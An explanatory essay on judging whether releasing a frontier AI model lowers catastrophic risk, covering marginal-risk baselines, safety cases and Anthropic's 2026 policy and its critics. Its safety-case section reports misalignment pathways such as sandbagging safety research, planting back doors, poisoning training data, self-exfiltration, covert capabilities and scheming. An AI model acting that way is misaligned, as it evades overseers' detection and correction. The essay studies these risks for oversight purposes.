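# How to argue and audit the claim that deploying a frontier AI model lowers catastrophic risk

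## What the claim says and who makes it

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, sometimes argue that releasing a model makes a catastrophe less likely than holding it back would. Suppose a company trains a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Criminals could use it to break into hospitals and power grids. The company releases it anyway because it expects the people who maintain the software to use the model to fix the flaws before anyone exploits them, which would leave the grid harder to attack than before. If that happens, the release has lowered the risk of catastrophe even though the model is dangerous.

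To judge whether this will happen, the company has to compare how the world as a whole would fare with the release and without it. Most of what the company can measure in its own laboratory concerns only the model, and it is easy to treat those measurements as evidence about the world.

### The basic terms

Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public, to selected users or inside the company. "Release" here means use outside the company. Internal use matters because a company can use a model it has not released to do much of its own research. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires the company to report on any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

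Catastrophic risk is the probability, over a stated period, of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. Anthropic instead applies the phrase to "the most severe potential harms", gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples, and deliberately avoids the numerical thresholds in laws such as California's SB 53. A collapse of the world's payment systems that killed few people might count under Anthropic's definition but not under the first. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a release lowers catastrophic risk simply because they have different events in mind.

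Absolute risk is the whole risk that a model poses, whatever others do. Marginal risk is the difference that the model makes, measured against a comparison case, which is the alternative to deploying it:

marginal risk = P(catastrophe if the company deploys) − P(catastrophe in the comparison case)

In an invented example, the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years is 5.0% if the company holds its model back. Releasing the model would add 0.4 percentage points of risk from the model itself and remove 0.6 points of risk from other sources by strengthening defenders, so the total would fall to 4.8%. The model's absolute risk is 0.4 points, and its marginal risk is minus 0.2 points. The marginal risk could be positive if the release were compared with a different alternative, such as releasing the model only to vetted defenders.

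Anthropic uses both terms in nearly this way. It defines absolute risk as the risk that remains after its safeguards, and it uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean arguing that its own systems' risks look smaller when compared with the risks that other developers' systems unavoidably pose. It also commits to admitting when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small.

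A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The evidence usually covers what the system can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold. Showing that a release lowers risk requires all of that, plus a second argument about what attackers, defenders, rivals and governments would do with and without the release.

### Four different statements

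Developers and their critics often slide between four statements that need quite different evidence.

| Statement | The comparison behind it | Can it be true while catastrophic risk rises? |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk: the model's own risk is low | The model's absolute risk against a tolerable level | Yes, up to that level |
| Small addition: the model adds little to existing risk | Total risk with the model against total risk without it | Yes, a little |
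| Net benefit: the model's benefits of all kinds outweigh its risks | Everything good against everything bad | Yes, if the other benefits are large enough |
| Net risk: the model lowers catastrophic risk | Total catastrophic risk with the deployment against a stated alternative | No |

Only the last is the net-risk claim. A company's defence of its safety record often supports a weaker claim. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of "gambling with our lives", the company answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Good safeguards are evidence of low risk, but they don't show whether anyone is safer because the model exists.

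The net-benefit claim is the easiest to mistake for the net-risk claim, because both involve weighing good against bad. Imagine a model that speeds up medical research enough to save 2 million lives in ten years, and whose release also raises the chance of human extinction in that decade by one in ten thousand. With about 8 billion people alive, the added danger comes to 800,000 expected deaths. Someone who counts only people now living would say that the benefits outweigh the risks by more than two to one. The release has still made catastrophe more likely. (Someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent may reject the net-benefit claim as well, but the net-risk claim is false on either way of counting.)

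Conversely, a model might make a catastrophe slightly less likely while causing so much fraud and lost work that people would be better off without it.

Anthropic describes the aim of its policy as making sure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". It requires each of its periodic Risk Reports to include a risk-benefit determination, which explains whether and why the benefits justify the risks. A company could pass this net-benefit test because of its model's medical benefits alone, so a favourable determination is not in itself a claim that the model lowers catastrophic risk.

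### The usual grounds

Developers who do go as far as the net-risk claim, or lean towards it, tend to rely on one or more of four grounds.

The software example depends on the model helping those who prevent harm more than those who cause it. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument in 2024 when he defended Meta's decision to give away its Llama models. He reasoned that if capable AI is widely deployed, large institutions can use it to keep smaller bad actors in check.

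Another argument for the claim is that a company learns how to make powerful AI safe by building and running it, and that a company without frontier models stops taking part in that work. Anthropic warns that responsible developers who stopped while others went on "would lose their ability to do safety research".

The argument from a lead is that a careful developer at the front can set standards that others follow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". He wrote in an October 2026 reply to a critic that the forces behind such a race are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier" (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

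Lastly, developers point to rivals' models, arguing that if a competitor already offers the same dangerous capability, or soon will, withholding one more model protects nobody. Anthropic calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis and requires explicit approval from its board and its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, when it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. By itself, this reasoning can only support the small-addition claim. If a rival's model already poses all of the danger, a new release leaves the risk unchanged. To show that the release lowers risk, the developer needs a further claim, for instance that users will leave a badly guarded rival model for its own.

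### From the founding argument to the 2026 policy

These grounds grew out of an older argument about whether people who fear AI should build it at all. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they thought that OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Their decision to start a competitor, when they could have campaigned against the technology, makes sense only if several things hold:

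1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not this company builds it.
2. It matters a good deal who is at the frontier when it comes.
3. This company will be more careful than the ones it competes with.
4. Its entry does not speed up the race by more than its care is worth.

Amodei made a version of this claim in a September 2026 essay, arguing that if careful companies stayed out, people would lose the technology's benefits or authoritarian states would end up controlling it. He also called moving too quickly "reckless" and described Anthropic's course as "a middle way"; NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes the passage. Coxon described the same belief less sympathetically when he left Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported that September. He wrote that the company's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because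 they believe no rival will act as responsibly.

In its first years, Anthropic combined this argument with a promise about its own models. The original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a given level of dangerous capability, the company would put stricter safeguards in place before going further. This committed Anthropic to keeping the absolute risk of its models acceptable, whatever its competitors did.

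Anthropic gave up that promise on 24 February 2026. In the announcement, the company reported some successes (Anthropic, 2026). The policy had pushed its staff to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's publication. But Anthropic also gave three reasons why the old structure no longer worked.

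The capability thresholds had proved blurry. Claude models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not establish that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for the highest levels also looked unachievable for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes the strongest standard of security for model weights, the files that make up a trained model, as "currently not possible".

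Those reasons explain why the promise was hard to keep, but they do not show that the world is better off without it. Anthropic makes that argument in version 3.1 of the policy, in force from 2 April 2026. It argues that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to work on safety while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", the careful developer would lose its capacity for safety research, and the result could be a less safe world. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, made a weaker claim when the policy changed, saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead, as Fortune (2026) recalled in June. His claim implies only that continuing might add nothing to the danger. The policy's argument is a net-risk claim, because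 if pausing alone makes the world less safe, continuing lowers the danger.

Anthropic hedges the argument by writing that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, and by keeping some commitments to wait. One applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model capable of automating AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Another applies if all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments of their own. Anthropic will then hold back until it at least matches them.

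This reasoning is an argument against pausing all development, and it only weakly supports releasing a particular model on a particular day. A company that stops all development may fall behind, but one that keeps training and studying its models can hold one back from the public for three months and still be at the frontier.

### The case against

The best-known public attack on this position is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and released on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories object that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and conclude that "Anthropic is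 not a safe AI company".

The first signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Leaders of groups that want to pause AI signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the count had passed 1,000 by 24 November. People with such different views cannot share an estimate of the danger, so the list is better evidence of how widely Anthropic is distrusted than of how risky its models are. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' specific charges, which concern conduct: pitching self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropping the commitment to pause alone, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. If the charges are right, they most weaken the argument from a lead, which depends on the leader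 being careful, and have little bearing on the claim that a model helps defenders patch software.

Other critics object to the effect on the race between AI companies. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter piece *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites a report by the evaluation group METR as evidence that Anthropic's use of AI to build AI has nearly doubled the speed of development. If a careful company's presence makes every company faster, its deployment lowers risk only if its care makes up for the lost time.

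Critics also reject the choice that Anthropic offers between racing and stopping alone. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants the company to halt its work on self-improving AI while pushing for binding law that makes its competitors halt too. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he holds that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances".

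Anthropic's replies in these weeks addressed its critics in general and did not answer the Statement point by point. NPR reported that at the share listing Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. That is a promise about low risk. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had sought "a race to the top on safety", to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. This is closer to a claim about the world. The frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted after 2023 are some evidence for it, though a published framework is much weaker evidence than a measured fall in risk.

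Amodei's fullest defence is his October reply, which came several weeks before the Statement. He conceded some mistakes but listed steps that had cost the company money, including strong filters on biological questions and support for state safety laws. Mowshowitz summarises him as defending the February change as necessary for flexibility. Costly steps are decent evidence that a company is sincere, but much weaker evidence that its presence at the frontier makes a catastrophe less likely, since a sincere company can still speed up the race.

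## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

A company that says its release lowers catastrophic risk is comparing two futures, and only one of them will happen. Nobody can check the comparison until the company has described both. The quantity at issue is the marginal risk, now with a stated period:

change in risk = P(catastrophe within the period, if the company deploys) − P(catastrophe within the period, in the comparison case)

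Each probability covers every source of catastrophe, including rivals' models, and accounts for how other people respond to the company's choice. A net-risk claim is the claim that the result is negative.

The result should be in percentage points, because the effect of a relative change depends on the size of the original risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so a 5% rise in the risk of heart attacks would kill many more people than the same rise in the risk of shark attacks. A company that halves a very rare danger may therefore do less good than one that cuts a common danger by 5%.

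The claim that deploying a model lowers catastrophic risk has to be specific enough to imply things people can observe early, such as how fast defenders fix the flaws the model finds. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a poor test. Suppose the five-year risk is 3.2% if a company holds its model back and 2.9% if it gives the model to a few vetted users. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then 96.8% in the first case and 97.1% in the second, so five quiet years would be almost no evidence about which choice was safer.

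### What the claimant has to fix in advance

The claimant has to specify which decision the claim covers. A company can train a model, use it internally, give it to vetted users, offer it to everyone through its own servers, or publish its weights, and evidence about one of these steps may be worthless for another. If the model already exists, thieves might steal it whether or not the company releases it, so much of the theft risk cancels out when comparing release with no release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that a developer cannot recall published weights or see by default what people do with them, and that users can train the safeguards away. The model in use a year later may therefore differ from the one the company tested. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that a comparison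 made at release does not settle how much harm the release will do later, and proposes predefined triggers for further evaluation.

The alternatives to release need as much detail as the release itself. "Not releasing" could mean that the company deletes the model, or that it keeps the model for its own researchers and goes on training a successor. The second is far more likely, and its risks are quite different.

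Whether a release lowers risk can depend on the period over which risk is measured. If a company gives everyone a model that finds software flaws, the release might raise risk over six months, while defenders are still patching, but lower it over five years. A longer period captures more of the benefit, but it also makes the estimate depend more on guesses about models that nobody has built yet. The futures being compared should cover the same calendar dates, or delaying the release will look safer merely because its period starts later.

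Whether the claim is true can also depend on which kinds of catastrophe it covers. Britain's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. A model that protects banks and hospitals could lower the risk of such events but also speed up an AI race that makes lasting loss of human control more likely. The claim that deploying it lowers catastrophic risk could then be true under the British definition but false under one limited to extinction and loss of control.

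Finally, the claimant has to say what other developers will do in each future. Assuming the worst of them makes the risk that a company adds look smaller. Suppose that a company's model would cause a catastrophe with probability p, and that everyone else's models would independently cause one with probability q. The total risk is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), so the company adds p(1 − q). If p is 1% and q is 3%, the company adds 0.97 percentage points. If q is 60%, it adds only 0.4 points, although its own model is just as dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company may behave recklessly partly because it reasons that its competitors will. Assumptions about rivals therefore need their own evidence, especially when the company making them stands to gain.

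### The possible comparison cases

The practice of measuring AI risk against a comparison case owes much to the argument over open weights. Critics had warned that freely available models would help people run scams, break into computers and make biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues asked how much of this danger was new. A model might give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so does the internet. They proposed six steps for each kind of misuse:

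1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Gather evidence of the added risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* applied its risk assessment steps to seven earlier studies and found the analysis incomplete in six. It concluded that those six could not show by themselves that open models had increased the danger, not that they were wrong. In its own trial of the method, it judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but considerable risk in faked sexual images of real people. The judgement about software concerned the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.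 A much stronger model could change that judgement even if the method is sound.

The method covers only part of what a net-risk claim needs. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it has no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and does not count the downsides of holding a model back. They also leave out scenarios in which AI takes over. Few evaluators apply even this method in full. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

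Several comparison cases are in use or available, and each answers a different question.

| Comparison case | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | How much danger does AI add altogether? |
| An earlier date | How much has the danger grown since then? |
| The developer's previous model | What does this upgrade add? |
| Rivals' models | What does this model add to what people can already get? |
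| Stopping development alone | Should this company stay in the race? |
| Keeping the model inside the company | Is this release better than none? |
| Delay | Is it better to release now or later? |
| Restricted release | Is it better to give the model to everyone or only to vetted users? |

Researchers estimate the total risk that AI adds by comparing the world with one that lacks it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), analysts first estimate each step of a scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimate it again with language models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the idea to cases such as a criminal group that breaks into a small company and demands a ransom for its data. The added risk is the difference in risk between a world where attackers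 gain nothing significant from AI and one where all the attackers in the scenario make full use of it. This estimate is useful to a government planning its defences, but a company cannot use it to work out what one more release would do. The approach is also hard to apply to loss of control, because a world without AI has no AI system that could escape human control.

An earlier date gives developers a fixed point of comparison. OpenAI's framework compares the help a model gives novices in making known biological or chemical weapons with the help from "tools available in 2021", while Google DeepMind's uses a "baseline without generative AI", according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). One of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. The difference between 2021 and 2023 matters because ChatGPT appeared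 in late 2022. A fixed date stops the standard from drifting, but it describes the real alternative less accurately every year, because attackers can already use other current models.

Comparing a model with the developer's previous one keeps the baseline current, but lets the accepted level of risk rise over time. If ten successive releases each add 0.1 points of risk, each looks nearly as safe as the one before, but together they add a full point. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a "slippery slope" when a developer judges each open-weights release against the previous one. European transport regulation avoids the problem by requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing one, so small increases cannot accumulate.

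Rivals' models raise the same difficulty across the whole industry. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk measured against competitors. The comparison is sound only under conditions that often fail, and even when it is sound it supports at most the small-addition claim. People on both sides lose track of this limit. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* attacks marginal risk as an excuse for unacceptable risk-taking, and a commenter replies that people who build advanced AI believe their contribution improves the odds of a good future. The reply doesn't answer the post, because the post attacks the small-addition claim while the reply defends something closer to the net-risk claim.

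Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two types of baseline that developers compare their models against. A "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies were inconsistent about which type they meant. They warn that if developers move towards post-AI baselines, each model could look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. They want developers to state their baseline and prepare to reduce the total risk in time.

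The Frontier Model Forum calls the same problem "risk creep", but it also says the fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others carry on with weaker safeguards. A developer can report results against both a pre-AI baseline, which shows how dangerous the world has become, and a post-AI baseline, which shows what one more model would change. Readers who see only the post-AI comparison cannot tell how far risk has drifted from the pre-AI level.

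These policies give less attention to delay and restricted release, although those are often the real alternatives when a company decides whether to deploy. Kapoor and colleagues allow for a comparison between open and restricted release, and they caution that the analyst should examine the restricted version's safeguards rather than assume it is safe. Vetted users can lose their passwords, and people can use prompts to get around a model's safeguards.

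### An example with three options

Suppose that a company has finished a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. It can keep the model for its own researchers, offer it to the public, or give it only to organisations that maintain important software. In each case it goes on training new models. Its analysts estimate the chance of a catastrophe from any source over the next five years:

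| Option | Five-year risk | Compared with no release | Compared with restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 3.2% | – | +0.3 points |
| General release | 3.0% | −0.2 points | +0.1 points |
| Restricted release | 2.9% | −0.3 points | – |

General release lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points compared with no release and raises it by 0.1 points compared with restricted release. This could happen if the vetted organisations do most of the useful patching and public access mainly adds attackers. A tenth of a point is one chance in a thousand, so if the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, choosing general release over restricted release means 10,000 more deaths in expectation.

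The comparison can be worth making even though no analyst knows the total risk to a tenth of a point, because much of that total is the same in every row. One analyst might put the risk without a release at 3.2% and another at 12%, and they could still agree that general release lowers it by 0.2 percentage points. Williams and colleagues say that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, partly because catastrophes are too rare to provide good statistics. That advantage disappears if the release changes the part of the risk assumed to be the same in every row, for instance by prompting a rival to hurry.

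### How the comparison goes wrong

If a company says only that general release "makes the world safer", a critic can answer that it makes the world more dangerous, and both can be right because they may be comparing release with different alternatives. They may then argue for months about how fast defenders patch software when they actually disagree about what else the company could have done. In Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally, the alternative is at least explicit, but anyone who uses that argument to defend the general release of a finished model is making a different comparison.

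A comparison that changes midway is harder to spot. Imagine that a company measures the harm from its model against what rivals already offer, which makes the harm look small, and measures the benefit against the tools of 2023, which makes the benefit look large. With invented figures, in percentage points:

| What the company compares with | Risk added | Risk removed | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
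| The tools of 2023, for both | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Rivals' current models, for both | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Rivals' models for harm, 2023 tools for benefit | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.50 |

Both consistent comparisons show that the release raises risk. The mixed comparison shows a large fall in risk that is not real, because defenders who could already use rivals' models gain little from one more. Each number in the last row is correct for the comparison it came from, so an auditor who checks the numbers one at a time will miss the error.

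This mistake is possible even within a single document. Anthropic's policy uses the 2023 comparison for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, while its marginal risk analysis compares the model with other developers' systems. Using both is fine as long as the two answers are kept separate, since one concerns when a model has become dangerous and the other whether to proceed in a dangerous industry.

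Leaving out an option is perhaps the easiest way to get a favourable result. If the row for restricted release is removed from the example, general release becomes the safest choice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats deployment, delay, restriction and further safeguards as separate options and discusses how developers should choose among them. Established methods include cost-benefit analysis and stress-testing each option against many possible futures, but they are largely untested for frontier AI. This leaves much room for judgement about which options to include.

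A claimant should at least compare the release with the safest alternative that the company could really carry out. The alternatives include delay, even when the company is eager to help defenders, since a few more months might let it strengthen a weak safeguard. They also include restricted release, which lets the company watch what vetted users achieve before it opens the model to everyone. A single estimate can miss the advantage of keeping that choice open, since the company cannot take back weights that it has published. Waiting also has a downside if attackers are about to get a similar model elsewhere, and a critic should include it in the comparison.

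### A testable statement

In the three-option example, a company could defend restricted release with a statement like this one:

> On 1 March 2027 we will give our model to 200 vetted organisations that maintain widely used software. We will not offer it to the public or publish its weights before 1 September 2027, when we will repeat this assessment. We estimate a 2.9% chance of catastrophe in the five years from 1 March 2027, compared with 3.2% if we keep the model for internal use and 3.0% if we offer it to the public on the same day. A catastrophe is any event, whatever its cause, that kills at least a million people or permanently ends human control over the future. Delaying the restricted release by three months would leave the risk slightly above 2.9%, because known kinds of flaw would stay open for longer. We assume that at least one rival will offer a similar model to the public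 by March 2028 whatever we do, and that our release will bring its date forward by less than a month. We will continue to train new models under every option. We will withdraw this claim and review all access if any of the following happens before 1 September 2027: the vetted organisations fix fewer than half of the severe flaws within 60 days of finding them; anyone outside those organisations gains lasting access to the model; attackers use a flaw that the model found to disrupt an essential service before a fix is available; a rival brings its release forward by more than a month in response to ours; or a rival gives defenders an equally good model before 1 May 2027, so that they would have had the same help without us.

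The numbers in the list are invented, and a real company would need to justify each of them. The statement is testable because the company commits to the numbers before it sees the results. Each of these observations would remove a reason to think the release lowered the risk of catastrophe, though none would prove that the release raised it. The item about a rival's timing is the hardest to check, because companies seldom publish the release dates they originally planned.

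## Estimating the risk that the release adds

In the restricted-release example, the company expects the five-year risk to fall by 0.3 percentage points. The company will usually know much more about the danger the release removes than about the danger it adds. It can count the flaws that defenders fix, but the harm it fears has never happened, and the people who might cause that harm don't publish their progress.

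A claimant therefore needs an upper estimate of the added risk before crediting the release with any reduction. The claimant should be able to justify this estimate and think the true added risk is unlikely to exceed it. Using the worst imaginable case instead would rule out every release.

Suppose that a release would remove 0.6 points of risk. Analysts estimate a 90% chance that it would also add 0.1 points and a 10% chance that it would add 6 points. The average addition is 0.69 points (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 6), which is more than the release removes, so by their estimates it makes a catastrophe more likely. If they had reported only the most likely addition, 0.1 points, they would have wrongly concluded that the release lowers risk by 0.5 points.

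The order of the estimates also matters. A team that already believes a release will remove 0.6 points of risk has a reason to stop looking for dangers when the ones on its list add up to 0.5.

### Building a safety case

The usual way to bound the added risk is a safety case. The developer lists the outcomes it must prevent, traces the pathways that could lead to each, gathers evidence about every pathway, and sets out the remaining doubts and how much they could change the estimate.

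Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a long example about misalignment, which roughly means that something objectionable in a model's reasoning influences what it does. The outcome to prevent is catastrophic harm that a model causes deliberately, so the analysis excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the eight pathways Anthropic considers, including that a model might do deliberately poor work on safety research, plant back doors in code, poison the training data of later models, or copy itself out of the company's control.

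For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = P(the misalignment exists) × harm if it exists × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

It adds up the results for known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. As Mowshowitz points out, this is an accounting identity. It is true whatever the risk is, so the accuracy of the estimate depends entirely on the evidence for each factor.

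Anthropic supports its estimates with eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to carry out a harmful plan without revealing it in their written reasoning or actions. Another is that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic is less sure about misalignment that appears only in particular situations. Among other doubts, it says that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that dangerous behaviour may appear suddenly as models grow.

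The claims depend on one another, and Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if its models did have strong covert capabilities. This dependence greatly affects the risk estimate. Three safeguards that each miss a dangerous model one time in ten will all miss it one time in a thousand if their failures are unrelated, but closer to one time in ten if the same hidden ability defeats all three.

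Anthropic also claims that its list of pathways is good enough. Mowshowitz argues that good answers on the eight listed pathways aren't reassuring about unlisted ones, because Anthropic had those eight in mind when it designed its defences, so they aren't a fair sample. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the Risk Report treats its other two dangers, automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons, less formally.

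A safety case can also be wrong as a whole. Suppose a company calculates that the risk is 0.01% if its assumptions hold, but there is a 2% chance that an important assumption is false, in which case the risk is 5%. The total risk is then about 0.11%. Roughly nine-tenths of that comes from the possibility that the case is mistaken, so more work on the 0.01% estimate would barely change the total.

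### Two objections to AI safety cases

Critics objected in 2026 that AI safety cases depart from established safety practice. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers look for hazards while they can still change the design. They examine the machine and the people and procedures around it, and they decide in advance how much risk is tolerable. An AI developer often does most of this work after training the model, with tests of the model as its main evidence. Even in established industries, a safety case can fail if people write it to confirm what they already believe. A British inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which killed 14 people, found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined its safety case.

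Anthropic's conduct in August gives the critics some support. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may give relevant actors significant uplift, meaning extra ability beyond what their other tools would provide, but finds that the models don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but a developer that rewrites a limit as its models approach it should show why the old limit was wrong and report whether the models would have met it.

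Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objects instead that companies are unlikely to produce a very strong safety case if progress is fast. He means a "high-assurance" case, which others can audit and which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the company's lifetime below about 0.25%. He gives a company less than a 20% chance of producing such a case if, within four years, it builds AI that outperforms top human experts.

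The company would need security that could withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. It would also have to deal with scheming, in which a model hides its aims until it can act on them. Greenblatt thinks it about 15% likely that the evidence on scheming will look quite favourable, and even then he would put the chance of scheming at around 3%. Getting from 3% to 0.25% would take a twelvefold reduction. Safeguards that work even against a scheming model might provide it, but he sees perhaps a 40% chance that a company couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction and stay competitive. On an optimistic estimate, earlier AI systems could speed up the research by six years' worth of work, but five of those years would come from systems so capable that the company would first have to show that they weren't sabotaging it.

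These figures are one researcher's judgements, and someone who thinks scheming is much less likely will reach a different answer. Anthropic concedes the point about speed. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that the company told prospective shareholders its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

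Greenblatt thinks that a company notably more responsible than its rivals should often continue without a high-assurance case, because it can use its models to reduce the danger from those rivals. This is a net-risk argument made without first showing that the company's own risk is low. An honest estimate of the added risk therefore matters more, because the company can't claim that this risk is negligible.

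### The estimate for novel biological weapons

Anthropic's Risk Report contains one estimate with enough numbers for a reader to check it. The estimate covers new biological or chemical weapons far more destructive than any in the past, which Anthropic thinks could do at least ten times the damage of COVID-19. Mowshowitz gives the ranges for three steps: a well-resourced actor tries to develop such a weapon, the attempt succeeds, and someone then releases the weapon, deliberately or by accident. The products for one actor in the table come from multiplying those ranges.

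| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| A given actor makes an attempt | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Use within a decade, given success | 5% | 20% |
| Product for one actor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Total per decade, as Anthropic gives it | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

The totals at both ends of the range are ten times the products, so the estimate implies about ten actors capable of trying. That number deserves as much scrutiny as the percentages, because the total grows almost in proportion to it. With thirty actors, the high end would be about 6% per decade. AI could increase the number by making such a project feasible for groups that now lack the experts.

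The multiplication is correct, but it treats the actors as identical. A state with a large weapons programme is more likely to try and more likely to succeed. Suppose that one actor has a 50% chance of trying and a 50% chance of success if it does, while the other nine have about a 5.6% chance of each. Both averages across the ten are still 10%, but at a 20% chance of use, the total is about 5.6% per decade, nearly three times the stated high end.

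The low end also implies that an attempt is unlikely. If ten actors each have a 1% chance of making an attempt, the chance that any of them tries is just under 10%. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic considers it likely that someone is already trying. If one attempt is certain, the low end rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000. The high end stays at 1 in 50 because ten actors with a 10% chance each already amount to one expected attempt.

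In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The word "possible" in that headline matters, because legitimate research on dangerous pathogens can look much the same. The cases make very low estimates of attempts harder to defend, but they provide little evidence about the chance that an attempt would succeed.

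Mowshowitz thinks the 5–20% for use is far too low, given the history of accidental releases, and would put the risk above 0.2% a year (roughly the high end) even without AI. Other estimates can look higher still because they cover different events. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts that yielded a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would either gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm. But a capability can exist for decades without anyone using it.

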